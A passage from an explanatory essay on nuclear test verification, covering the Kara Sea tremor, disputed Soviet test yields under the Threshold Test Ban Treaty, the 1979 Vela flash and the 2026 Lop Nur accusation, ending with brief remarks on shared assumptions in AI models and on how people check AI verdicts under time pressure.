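Secrecy slowed the correction further. The Air Force study and the committee's September report were classified. Robert North, the director of the prototype data centre, was due to present its unclassified analysis, which found that the event was most likely an earthquake, to about 200 specialists on 25 September. Defense Department officials objected and withdrew permission. The official who cancelled the talk told Smith that nobody had yet vetted it, while others privately called the cancellation censorship. As a result, many of the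 people best able to challenge the government's position missed a chance to see the centre's data.

Sykes also believes that opponents of the treaty leaked the story to show that nobody could verify a test ban. The story's information was out of date when it was published, and it appeared shortly before President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, but neither fact shows who leaked it or why. This motive would not explain Bell's position in October, because the White House wanted the Senate to approve the treaty.

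### What the claim cost

RFE/RL (1997) reported that Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. The claim spread in Washington before anyone corrected it. On 29 August, Senator Jon Kyl was already treating the event as a Russian violation and asking when the administration would get serious about such cases.

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, after opponents argued that the United States could not detect cheating. Sykes notes that the CIA had never admitted to misjudging the Kara Sea event. He argues that senators received further bad advice in 1999 because the agency had not changed its procedures or disciplined those responsible. That is his inference, and many senators had other reasons to vote against the treaty. Still, seismologists had located the tremor correctly with their best array out of action, which should have been evidence that monitoring worked, but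 treaty opponents were able to use the event to argue that it didn't.

### What a correction would have needed

The government could have withdrawn its accusation in August without deciding what had caused the tremor. It had alleged a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, and reliably locating the tremor at sea was enough to refute that. If the alert had specified which finding would cancel it, the government could have withdrawn it on the basis of Ringdal's fax or the data centre's reviewed location while scientists went on studying the cause.

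Someone should also have been responsible for sending corrections to everyone who had received the alert, including the diplomats who had protested to Russia. The alert should have shown the data centre's estimate of the event's location beside the committee's, with the reason for discarding two stations. Readers would then have known that the specialists disagreed with the computers and could have asked why.

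Faster access to outside data would have helped too. Ringdal writes that most of the extra recordings he used were in principle available almost immediately, but collecting them took time because nobody had set up a way to retrieve them online. Richards and Kim wanted government forums that could weigh such evidence for policymakers, because much of the expertise was outside the agencies.

The outside panel also provided a review by people who had not issued the alert, which had been missing until then. Its conclusion led the CIA and the White House to drop the claim within about a week, as Smith reported on 4 November. Most of the evidence the panel needed had been available since early September.

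## Can a method be wrong in the same direction for years?

Yes, from 1976 until well into the 1980s, the United States overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests because it relied on a formula fitted mainly to explosions in Nevada. It accused the Soviet Union, first privately and then publicly, of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Unlike the Kara Sea accusation of 1997, which came from one mishandled event, this error recurred in test after test, and applying the formula more carefully did nothing to remove it.

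### A limit on yield

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974. Stations around the world can easily detect and identify an explosion of 150 kilotons, so the monitors' main task was to estimate its yield, the energy it released. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the 150-kiloton limit probably had little to do with how well monitors could estimate yields. Fred Iklé, who by then ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure after the defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

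The limit applied from 31 March 1976. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they would comply. The treaty also required each government to disclose the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. Senators withheld approval partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements.

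### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate yield from body-wave magnitude with a formula of this kind:

mb = A + B log(yield) + site correction

The logarithm is to base 10 and the yield is in kilotons. A and B come from explosions of known yield. The US government kept its own values secret, but 0.75 is a reasonable figure for B. Sykes (1991) obtained 0.79 in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*.

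Most of the known explosions were in Nevada, where the upper mantle, the rock below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is older and colder, and absorbs less. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and anyone who leaves out the site correction will overestimate the Soviet bomb's size. The formula also used some French tests in the Sahara, but these did not reveal the problem because the mantle there is probably hot too.

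The LONGSHOT test of 1965 was a warning that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. The test released 80 kilotons under an Alaskan island, where the rock beneath is colder than in Nevada, and the formula gave 300. With B at 0.75, this 3.75-fold overestimate corresponds to a magnitude difference of about 0.43.

Most later estimates of the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan were between 0.3 and 0.45. If it was 0.35, the uncorrected formula multiplies every Soviet yield by

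10^(0.35 / 0.75) = 2.9

A test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would then appear to be about 440 kilotons.

### Why more stations did not help

Seismic stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion, mostly because the rock beneath them differs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, gave the typical scatter as 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. If the stations' errors are independent, averaging the readings divides the scatter by the square root of the number of stations, but it does not change an error that every reading shares.

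Here is what the uncorrected formula would give for a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, with a scatter of 0.3 at each station:

| Stations | Scatter left in the average | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 440 kilotons | 70 to 2,800 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 440 kilotons | 250 to 790 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 440 kilotons | 370 to 530 |

The range from a single station includes the true yield but is too wide to be of much use. With 100 stations the estimate looks precise, but the true yield is far outside the range. An analyst who saw only the shrinking range would have become increasingly confident of a violation that had not occurred.

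Combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave doesn't remove an error they all share. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but that improvement applies only to random error.

### The case for a violation

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit applied, the US Air Force unit that monitors nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the yield formula needed a correction for the test site. But the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

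Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the correction as 0.2 and say that the evidence at the time already pointed to at least 0.4. If the true difference was 0.35, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still have looked like 240. A low correction makes sense in an alarm, but the government treated these deliberately high estimates as evidence of violations. Between 1981 and 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Others went further, claiming 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear test detection*.

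The best argument for a violation compared Soviet tests with one another, so it did not depend on the size of the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Soviet tests roughly doubled in size within about a year of the 1977 change. The earlier and later tests were at the same site, so differences in the rock could not explain the increase. Either the later tests were around 300 kilotons, or the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield. The Heritage Foundation found the second explanation hard to believe, especially since the Soviet Union was deploying missiles with much larger warheads and, in the foundation's view, had broken other arms treaties.

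The largest magnitudes did rise. On Evernden and Marsh's figures, they went from 5.8 soon after the limit took effect to 6.2 in later years, which implies that yields roughly tripled. But this does not show that the later tests were illegal. Sykes calculates that from 1970 until June 1979 the Soviet Union carried out only three tests between 120 and 400 kilotons at any of its sites, all in 1972 and 1973. It had therefore stopped testing in that range before the treaty existed, and the small tests of 1976 to 1978 continued that pattern. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions speculation that the Soviet Union later moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

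### The seismologists' reply

Critics of the accusation needed a way to measure Soviet yields that hot rock under Nevada could not distort. Surface waves were one option because they largely avoid the hot mantle. Jack Evernden and John Filson had used them to show the difference between the sites as early as 1971. When Evernden and Marsh applied both methods to 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times larger than surface waves did. Correcting the formula by 0.35 to 0.45 made the two sets of estimates agree.

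Surface waves can also give a wrong yield, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, which changes the waves. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes therefore calibrated on Soviet tests that had released little or no such stress. Their 1984 paper, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, found that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. One would expect many different bombs to have yields near 150 kilotons if a country were testing up to the limit.

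Other evidence also supported a correction. Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them, and the travel times of these waves implied a correction of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan. Otto Nuttli studied Lg waves, which the crust traps and carries over long distances. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* credits his 1986 work with winning wide acceptance for a correction of about 0.35.

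One check came from outside seismology. American intelligence agencies estimated that the warheads on several new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Using a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of the five largest tests in the relevant period before the limit were 600 to 800 kilotons, a size with no known use in a Soviet warhead. Using 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range estimated for the new warheads. The comparison assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield.

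Even with a good correction, some estimates inevitably remained above 150 kilotons, because about half of all tests conducted exactly at a limit will appear to exceed it. The 1988 report's *Executive Summary* says that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimates over 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that roughly as many American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way. The six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh's best correction still left five tests averaging about 175 kilotons, and they expected some undiscovered seismological detail to explain the excess.

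### The correction grew but the accusation stayed

Government panels recommended larger corrections several times over the following decade, and officials adopted them. By 1988 the government was using a figure meant to best suit tests near 150 kilotons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had told Congress in 1985 that it saw no evidence of cheating. Its view deserves some weight, because a weapons laboratory had little to gain from making a test limit look verifiable.

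The United States kept making the accusation even after the numbers that had first supported it no longer did. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency testified that the evidence for a likely violation had grown stronger. When asked for his reasoning, he said the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Lack of proof that a state is obeying a treaty is a reason to want better measurements, but it is very weak evidence that the state is breaking the treaty. The government next changed the strength of its wording in February 1990, when it wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been over the limit.

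### Measuring on site in 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, shortening it. They use the rate of shortening to work out how fast the shock is spreading, and calculate the yield from that speed. The administration said the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large tests in familiar rock. But misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

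The two countries tried it out in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The two countries had agreed that each bomb would have a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. The official results stayed secret, but Sykes cites a *New York Times* report that the American and Soviet instruments in Kazakhstan gave 115 and 122 kilotons.

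Those figures matched the estimates seismologists were getting with a site correction and from Lg waves. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres and got 118 kilotons from a formula based on Nevada tests. The Nevada formula worked for Lg waves because they stay in the crust. Without a correction of 0.35, the P-wave formula would have given about 350 kilotons for the same explosion.

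The Nevada half of the experiment was awkward for the American side. According to van der Vink and Paine, press reports put the CORRTEX results for the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which is over the limit, while the Soviet news agency said distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. US officials replied that the test was clearly legal. They were probably right, since the excess was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. Seismologists had for years made the same argument about Soviet tests that appeared to exceed the limit.

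A calibration also applies to past tests, because their seismograms still exist. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued before the experiment that a government with illegal tests to hide would never have offered to let the Americans calibrate its site. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many early tests. The Heritage Foundation had warned that such figures might be false, so Sykes built a formula from explosions elsewhere and compared its results with the published yields. For two tests announced as 165 and 140 kilotons, he calculated 154 and 138.

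Sykes found all the tests at the site from 1976 to mid-1988 consistent with the treaty. He estimated five at 157 to 170 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, and acknowledged that he could not rule out violations of 10 per cent or less. Estimates for single tests were still uncertain. He and his colleagues put the test of 27 October 1984 at 140 kilotons in work published in 1988, but in 1991 he put it at 170. A violation as large as officials had feared would have been much easier to detect. For example, Sykes was confident that a test in July 1973, estimated at 193 kilotons, had exceeded 150, although no limit applied to it.

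A new protocol in 1990 let each country take CORRTEX measurements at the other's tests of 50 kilotons or more, and record those tests at seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the United States ratified the treaty in December, more than 16 years after signing it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used their new rights there.

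### Was the quarrel really about measurement?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was mainly about whether to limit nuclear testing at all. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits, and an unsettled argument about a 150-kiloton threshold kept attention away from a complete ban. Their best evidence is how the government treated opportunities to learn more. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, although the Soviet government seemed willing. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", while complaining that there was too little data to support the claimed accuracy of seismic methods. A Pentagon official who had just left office wrote that some colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. It cannot detect secret tests,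 so time spent on it did not bring a complete ban any closer.

They also accuse officials of misusing the margin of error. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40, and a government planning to cheat could not know which way the random error would go. The chance that two such tests would both escape notice is about 1 in 1,600.

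Paine, van der Vink and Sykes were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations around the Kazakhstan site, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing more stations. Sykes, a leading critic of the accusation, had helped negotiate the treaty.

The strongest reply is that the measurement problem was real and came first. The Carter administration wanted a complete test ban, but it too protested Soviet tests when the Air Force's estimates were high. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured a Soviet explosion on site, and the official seismic method was accurate only to within a factor of 2 even without the bias. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* sets out the official position that remote seismology was not accurate enough to verify the treaty. On this view, insisting on access was right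 because it eventually led to the experiment that settled the question.

Each account explains part of the record. A genuine error explains how the accusation began, since people who wanted opposite things from the treaty believed the same figures. Van der Vink and Paine's explanation is more convincing on why the finding persisted after it was corrected, and why the White House turned down seismic stations that would have tested it. Insisting on access eventually helped, but calibrating the site required only a few on-site measurements, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology would then be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

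### Agreement that confirms nothing

Every estimate relied on the same assumption about the rock, so the accusation remained unconfirmed even though dozens of stations agreed about each Soviet test, one test after another appeared too large, and the French explosions fitted the Nevada formula. AI models that learned from the same examples can likewise agree just because they share an assumption.

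Surface waves could reveal a conflict because they did not depend on that assumption, but officials could still choose to distrust the surface waves instead. Only an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site could show directly which method was wrong and by how much. The 1965 LONGSHOT test in Alaska had shown that the Nevada formula could fail elsewhere, but the size of the error was specific to Alaska.

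Even a formula calibrated on a known explosion can give wrong yields elsewhere on the same test site. Ringdal (1989) compared P-wave magnitudes with the published Soviet yields and found a difference of 0.13 between two explosions, one in the south-west of the Kazakhstan site and one in the north-east. With B at 0.75, that changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5. An analyst who calibrated the formula in one area and used it in the other could mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for one of more than 220.

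## What can be concluded when confirmation never comes?

Even without confirmation, investigators can work out which explanations the evidence excludes and roughly how likely the others are. Sometimes the right official answer about the cause is "unresolved". Two suspected nuclear tests illustrate this. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion. The evidence for a bomb has grown stronger over the decades but is still not proof. In June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint tremor from the region of China's Lop Nur test site, and in February 2026 the US government publicly called it a nuclear test. The public evidence about the tremor is too weak to support a conclusion either way.

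### Why a double flash suggests a bomb

A nuclear explosion in the air gives off light in two pulses. X-rays from the bomb heat the surrounding air into a small fireball, which produces a flash lasting about a thousandth of a second. A shock wave then spreads out ahead of the fireball and makes the air glow and turn opaque. This hides the much hotter gas inside, so the light dims. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again and the hot interior shines through, producing a second pulse that lasts longer and carries most of the light. The delay between the pulses increases with the bomb's yield, so it also gives a rough estimate of that yield.

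Lightning and other common sources of bright light do not follow this pattern, so the US Vela satellites carried pairs of light sensors, set to different sensitivities, to watch for nuclear tests in the atmosphere. According to doc.surf's *Vela incident*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the satellites had previously detected 41 such tests, and other evidence, such as fallout, had confirmed every one.

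At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, both sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. According to TheCollector's *The Vela Incident*, the source was thought to be an explosion of two to three kilotons. The National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the light could have come from anywhere in a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the tip of Africa. No other satellite recorded the flash, because the others were pointed elsewhere or blocked by cloud.

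### The White House panel and its critics

According to Burr and Cohen's *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016), a panel of scientists working for the CIA found in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House set up a larger panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In mid-1980 that panel concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, although it could not rule out a bomb.

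The panel doubted that the satellite had detected a nuclear explosion, mainly because the ratio between the two sensors' readings during the second pulse differed from the ratio in earlier tests. Light from a distant explosion should reach both sensors equally, so the ratio should have been about the same. Something small and close to the satellite could look brighter to one sensor than to the other. The panel therefore thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*).

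The lack of other clear signs of a bomb also counted against one. The 41 earlier detections suggest that a double flash was a very reliable sign of a test, but also that real tests left other traces. If 7 per cent of real tests left no other trace, there would be only about a 1 in 20 chance of confirming 41 in a row. However, the earlier tests included French and Chinese ones, and those countries were known to be testing. Monitors could more easily miss the fallout from one small, secret explosion over a remote ocean.

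Many officials and scientists in the US government disagreed with the panel. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory both thought a nuclear explosion was the better explanation. The laboratory had analysed underwater sound and traced signals to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico had also recorded an unusual wave in the upper atmosphere moving from south-east to north-west, but this is weaker evidence because storms and other natural disturbances can cause such waves too.

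One senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", according to the History News Network. The administration had a reason to prefer the meteoroid explanation. The main suspects were South Africa and Israel, a close American partner, and both had joined the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea. But the study's conclusion may still have been honest, since the sensor readings did not match.

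### What later studies added

The meteoroid explanation has become harder to defend. Wright and De Geer compared it with modern research on space dust and high-speed impacts and found it much less likely than the 1980 panel had assumed. Space.com's *The Vela Incident* points out that the panel offered no model of how such an impact would produce the signal.

Wright and De Geer also argue that the mismatch arose because the satellite, which was ten years old, was giving abnormal background readings. Tests of its sensors after the event showed similar behaviour. If Wright and De Geer are right, the panel's best evidence against a bomb came from a fault in an ageing instrument.

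In a companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) examine evidence that did not come from the satellite. They argue that iodine-131 found in the thyroids of Australian sheep fits fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. Iodine-131 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of eight days, so the sheep must have taken it in recently. De Geer and Wright also argue that the underwater sounds support the case for a test.

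The iodine-131 and the sound would count as confirmation if they held up, because neither depends on the light sensors. But other sources, such as reactors and medical isotope plants, also release iodine-131, and linking it to the flash requires reconstructing the winds of 1979. De Geer and Wright had to rely on letters and papers describing the Navy's analysis of the sound, which is still secret. De Geer also used radioactive traces to argue that North Korea conducted a test in 2010, but later seismic work weakened that claim considerably.

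A nuclear explosion is now the more likely explanation of the 1979 flash. Who was responsible is less certain. Most suspicion has fallen on Israel, perhaps with South African help, but the light, iodine and sound can at best show that there was an explosion and roughly where it happened.

### The accusation about Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which muffles an explosion inside a large cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated the test ban treaty.

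On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He also said the data did not fit an earthquake at all, or mining blasts (Ammon News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later in Geneva, he used the weaker phrase "probable explosion", according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna.

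On the day of the accusation, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he said it had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. CTBTO (2026) added that the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far below that level, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

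*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why Floyd's account changed. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one answered reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes. But the earlier statement gave more reassurance than the data justified, since a network that cannot identify explosions this small should find nothing that looks like a test whether or not one took place.

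The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a small signal of its own at 09:18, which it thought equivalent to an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion. NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. The warning is serious because the Kara Sea dispute had shown how much the ratio of P to S waves can vary over short distances. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

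Satellite images did not help much. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. A test could still have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without disturbing the surface.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. More than three months earlier, in October 2025, President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

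### One explosion, two events or an earthquake?

The published accounts differ on how many events there were. Yeaw describes one explosion, while the CTBTO describes two events. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money cites a seismologist who noticed an additional signal in the American government's published record, about 10 seconds before the one the government labelled as the explosion.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. That is possible, but *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), in Science, notes that two ordinary earthquakes could produce the same sequence.

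The CTBTO's coordinates are probably not precise enough to settle whether the two events fit a collapse or whether the source was at the test site. At a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in a signal's direction moves its estimated source by about 63 kilometres. Taken literally, the coordinates do not fit a collapse, because they put the events about 60 kilometres apart and a cavity collapses in place. According to Osugi, they are also more than 100 kilometres from the test site, although Yeaw and SWP put the source at the site itself.

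The estimated yield depends heavily on whether there was a cavity. The State Department estimates 10 tons. SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40, the usual range for decoupling in hard rock, and gets 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. This is circular, because the only reason to multiply is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, a few tons of ordinary explosives could have caused the tremor.

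The type of rock also affects how well an explosion can be muffled, or decoupled. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling, but Liang points out that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, where muffling works less well than in salt.

Christopher Wright, who argues that the 1979 flash was nuclear, is sceptical about this case. He told *Science* that nothing published about the signal shows that it came from an explosion, that any explosion was nuclear, or that it happened at the test site. A stronger event in the same region, a magnitude 4.8 tremor near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022, has been much easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves at stations across central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of nuclear tests.

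### How unusual was the tremor?

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) searched the network's recordings for small events that its bulletin had missed. He looked for signals resembling those of 76 known events, in an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres that includes the test site. He reports 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were at places with a history of activity, and their timing suggested mining and other industry.

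A computer made the list and no analyst has reviewed it, so some of the events may be false. Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test and did not single out an event at 09:18. His method might miss a test at a new place, because it looks for signals similar to ones already on record. Still, the search suggests that small events are common in the region and that most are missing from the official bulletin, which Kitov estimates is complete only above about magnitude 4.

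It therefore matters how American analysts picked out the tremor. Suppose that natural or industrial events near the test site produce a similar signal once a month. If a spy had already reported a test on 22 June, the chance of such a signal appearing that day by coincidence would be only about 1 in 30, so the tremor would be useful support for the spy's report. But if analysts had searched all the recordings from June 2020 to February 2026, they could have expected to find more than 60 such signals, and finding one would mean very little.

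Yeaw declined to tell a reporter whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. UNITED24 Media cites a *Washington Post* report of March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests, but outsiders cannot judge the basis for that belief. In a newspaper column published by RCTWG (2026), a working group on tsunami hazards in California, the writer guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event re-emerged. If she is right, it would still matter whether the program had checked a date it was given or searched years of data.

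### Developments in autumn 2026

American officials said that by September 2026 the two governments were discussing the allegation privately. CNN reported on 6 October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. Three days after CNN's report, senior Chinese officials denied that they had proposed any visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

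On 8 October Yeaw repeated the accusation at an American event at the United Nations and argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size. Several diplomats called his presentation "confrontational". The reports mention no new evidence about the tremor.

A visit could still be useful, though any xenon from 2020 decayed long ago. Instruments at the surface can detect underground cavities from changes in gravity or electrical resistance. Finding a cavity at Lop Nur would make decoupling more plausible, but it would not show what had exploded there or when. The accusation would be weaker if inspectors found no cavity, but only if they had chosen where to look.

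### Comparing the two cases

| | 1979 flash | 2020 tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | A distinctive double flash, recorded by one satellite | A weak signal, with one good station |
| Evidence of a different kind | Iodine in sheep and underwater sound, both disputed | None made public |
| Secret evidence | The US Navy's analysis of the sound | Unknown |
| Main suspects | Israel and South Africa | China |
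| US government's public position | Probably not nuclear | A nuclear test |

Judging by the public evidence, the US government played down the stronger case in 1980 and asserted the weaker one in 2026. Secret intelligence about China could justify this, but political convenience would also explain it. A finding of "nuclear" would have forced a confrontation with a partner in 1980, whereas in 2026 it supported an argument the administration was already making about China and testing.

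Suspicion of China was reasonable. In 2019 the State Department reported that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. China has carried out only 45 known tests and is expanding its arsenal, so it could learn a lot from further testing. Satellite images show new tunnels and other construction at Lop Nur, although there is similar work at the American and Russian test sites. All this is evidence about what China might do, but counting it again when interpreting an ambiguous signal would repeat the mistake analysts made with the Kara Sea tremor.

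More recordings would have helped in both cases. In 1979 the signal was clear but the instrument was in doubt, so a recording from another satellite would have almost eliminated the meteoroid theory. Nobody disputes that the ground moved in 2020, but recordings from more stations could show where the source was, how deep it was and whether there were one or two events. Paul Richards, who helped make the case for an earthquake in 1997, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have such recordings. China's earthquake agency runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders.

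### When "unresolved" is the right finding

People with the same data can reach opposite conclusions without either side being careless. Suppose that a signal like the one from Makanchi is five times as likely to come from an explosion as from an earthquake. An analyst who thought beforehand that there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion should now put it at about 5 per cent. One who began at 50 per cent should put it at about 83 per cent. (The factor of five is only an illustration, and neither figure is the chance that an explosion was nuclear.)

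A technical body should therefore report how strongly the data favour each explanation, and leave governments to combine that with what they already believed. NORSAR came close to doing this. It identified the feature that pointed to an explosion, explained why an earthquake could also produce it, and described the limits of having only one good station. This shows readers that better seismic recordings could change the answer.

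Evidence can make one explanation more likely, or rule some out, even when a case remains unresolved. A bomb is the more likely cause of the 1979 flash, but this has not been confirmed. For the 2020 tremor, investigators can exclude a large explosion in close contact with the rock, but not a small chemical blast, a muffled nuclear test or an earthquake.

A finding of "unresolved" is less useful if it hides a choice not to look. Publishing the Navy's study of underwater sound would let outsiders test some of the best evidence from 1979. China could release its seismic recordings, and the United States could at least disclose whether other intelligence had pointed to 22 June before anyone examined the tremor. As long as governments withhold such material, they may know the answer to a question that the public has to leave unresolved.

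### How accuser and accused can exploit it

An accuser can use the uncertainty to shift the burden of proof. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but argues that China's failure to offer convincing counterarguments makes the accusation look more serious. Withholding seismic data counts slightly against China, since the data could clear it. But a secretive government might withhold the data anyway, and no state can easily prove that a tremor on its territory was not a muffled explosion.

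*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, infers that American agencies were highly confident because members of Congress with access to the secret assessments had not disputed them. Their silence is weak evidence of what the assessments contain, because they are not allowed to discuss secret evidence in public.

Yeaw uses a signal from the treaty's own network as proof of a violation, while arguing that the network cannot verify the treaty. Both claims could be true if secret intelligence supplies what the network lacks. If it does not, the network's weakness is also a reason to doubt the accusation. The American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, and SWP warns that the allegations might provide a legal justification for resuming tests. An unresolved event could therefore lead to a real nuclear explosion.

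An accused state can exploit the same uncertainty by treating a lack of proof as proof of innocence. When China called the accusation "completely groundless", it went further than the evidence supports, since that evidence includes a signal with some features of an explosion. A government that doesn't want to act can also welcome doubt about another state's conduct, as critics believed the Carter administration did in 1980.

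Doubt can also disappear from the record without any new evidence. In December 1979, American intelligence agencies wrote a memorandum on who might have caused the flash. They began by assuming that there had been a nuclear explosion, because the National Security Council had asked them to (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *The 22 September 1979 Event*, 1979). But the same archive, summarizing what appears to be another copy, writes that the memorandum "concludes that it was a nuclear explosion" (Wilson Center Digital Archive). Someone who read only that summary would mistake the assumption for independent evidence of a bomb.

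## How well do people check AI verdicts when time is short?

People catch many of an AI system's errors but miss a substantial share, and a deadline can make them rely on the system more. In medical experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI advice usually made experts more accurate overall, but wrong advice led some to abandon correct judgments. Written explanations have not reliably prevented this. The safest verdicts to act on quickly are those with an easy test that anyone can run.

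A reviewer who looks only at the same evidence cannot confirm a verdict, but that review may be the only check available in time.

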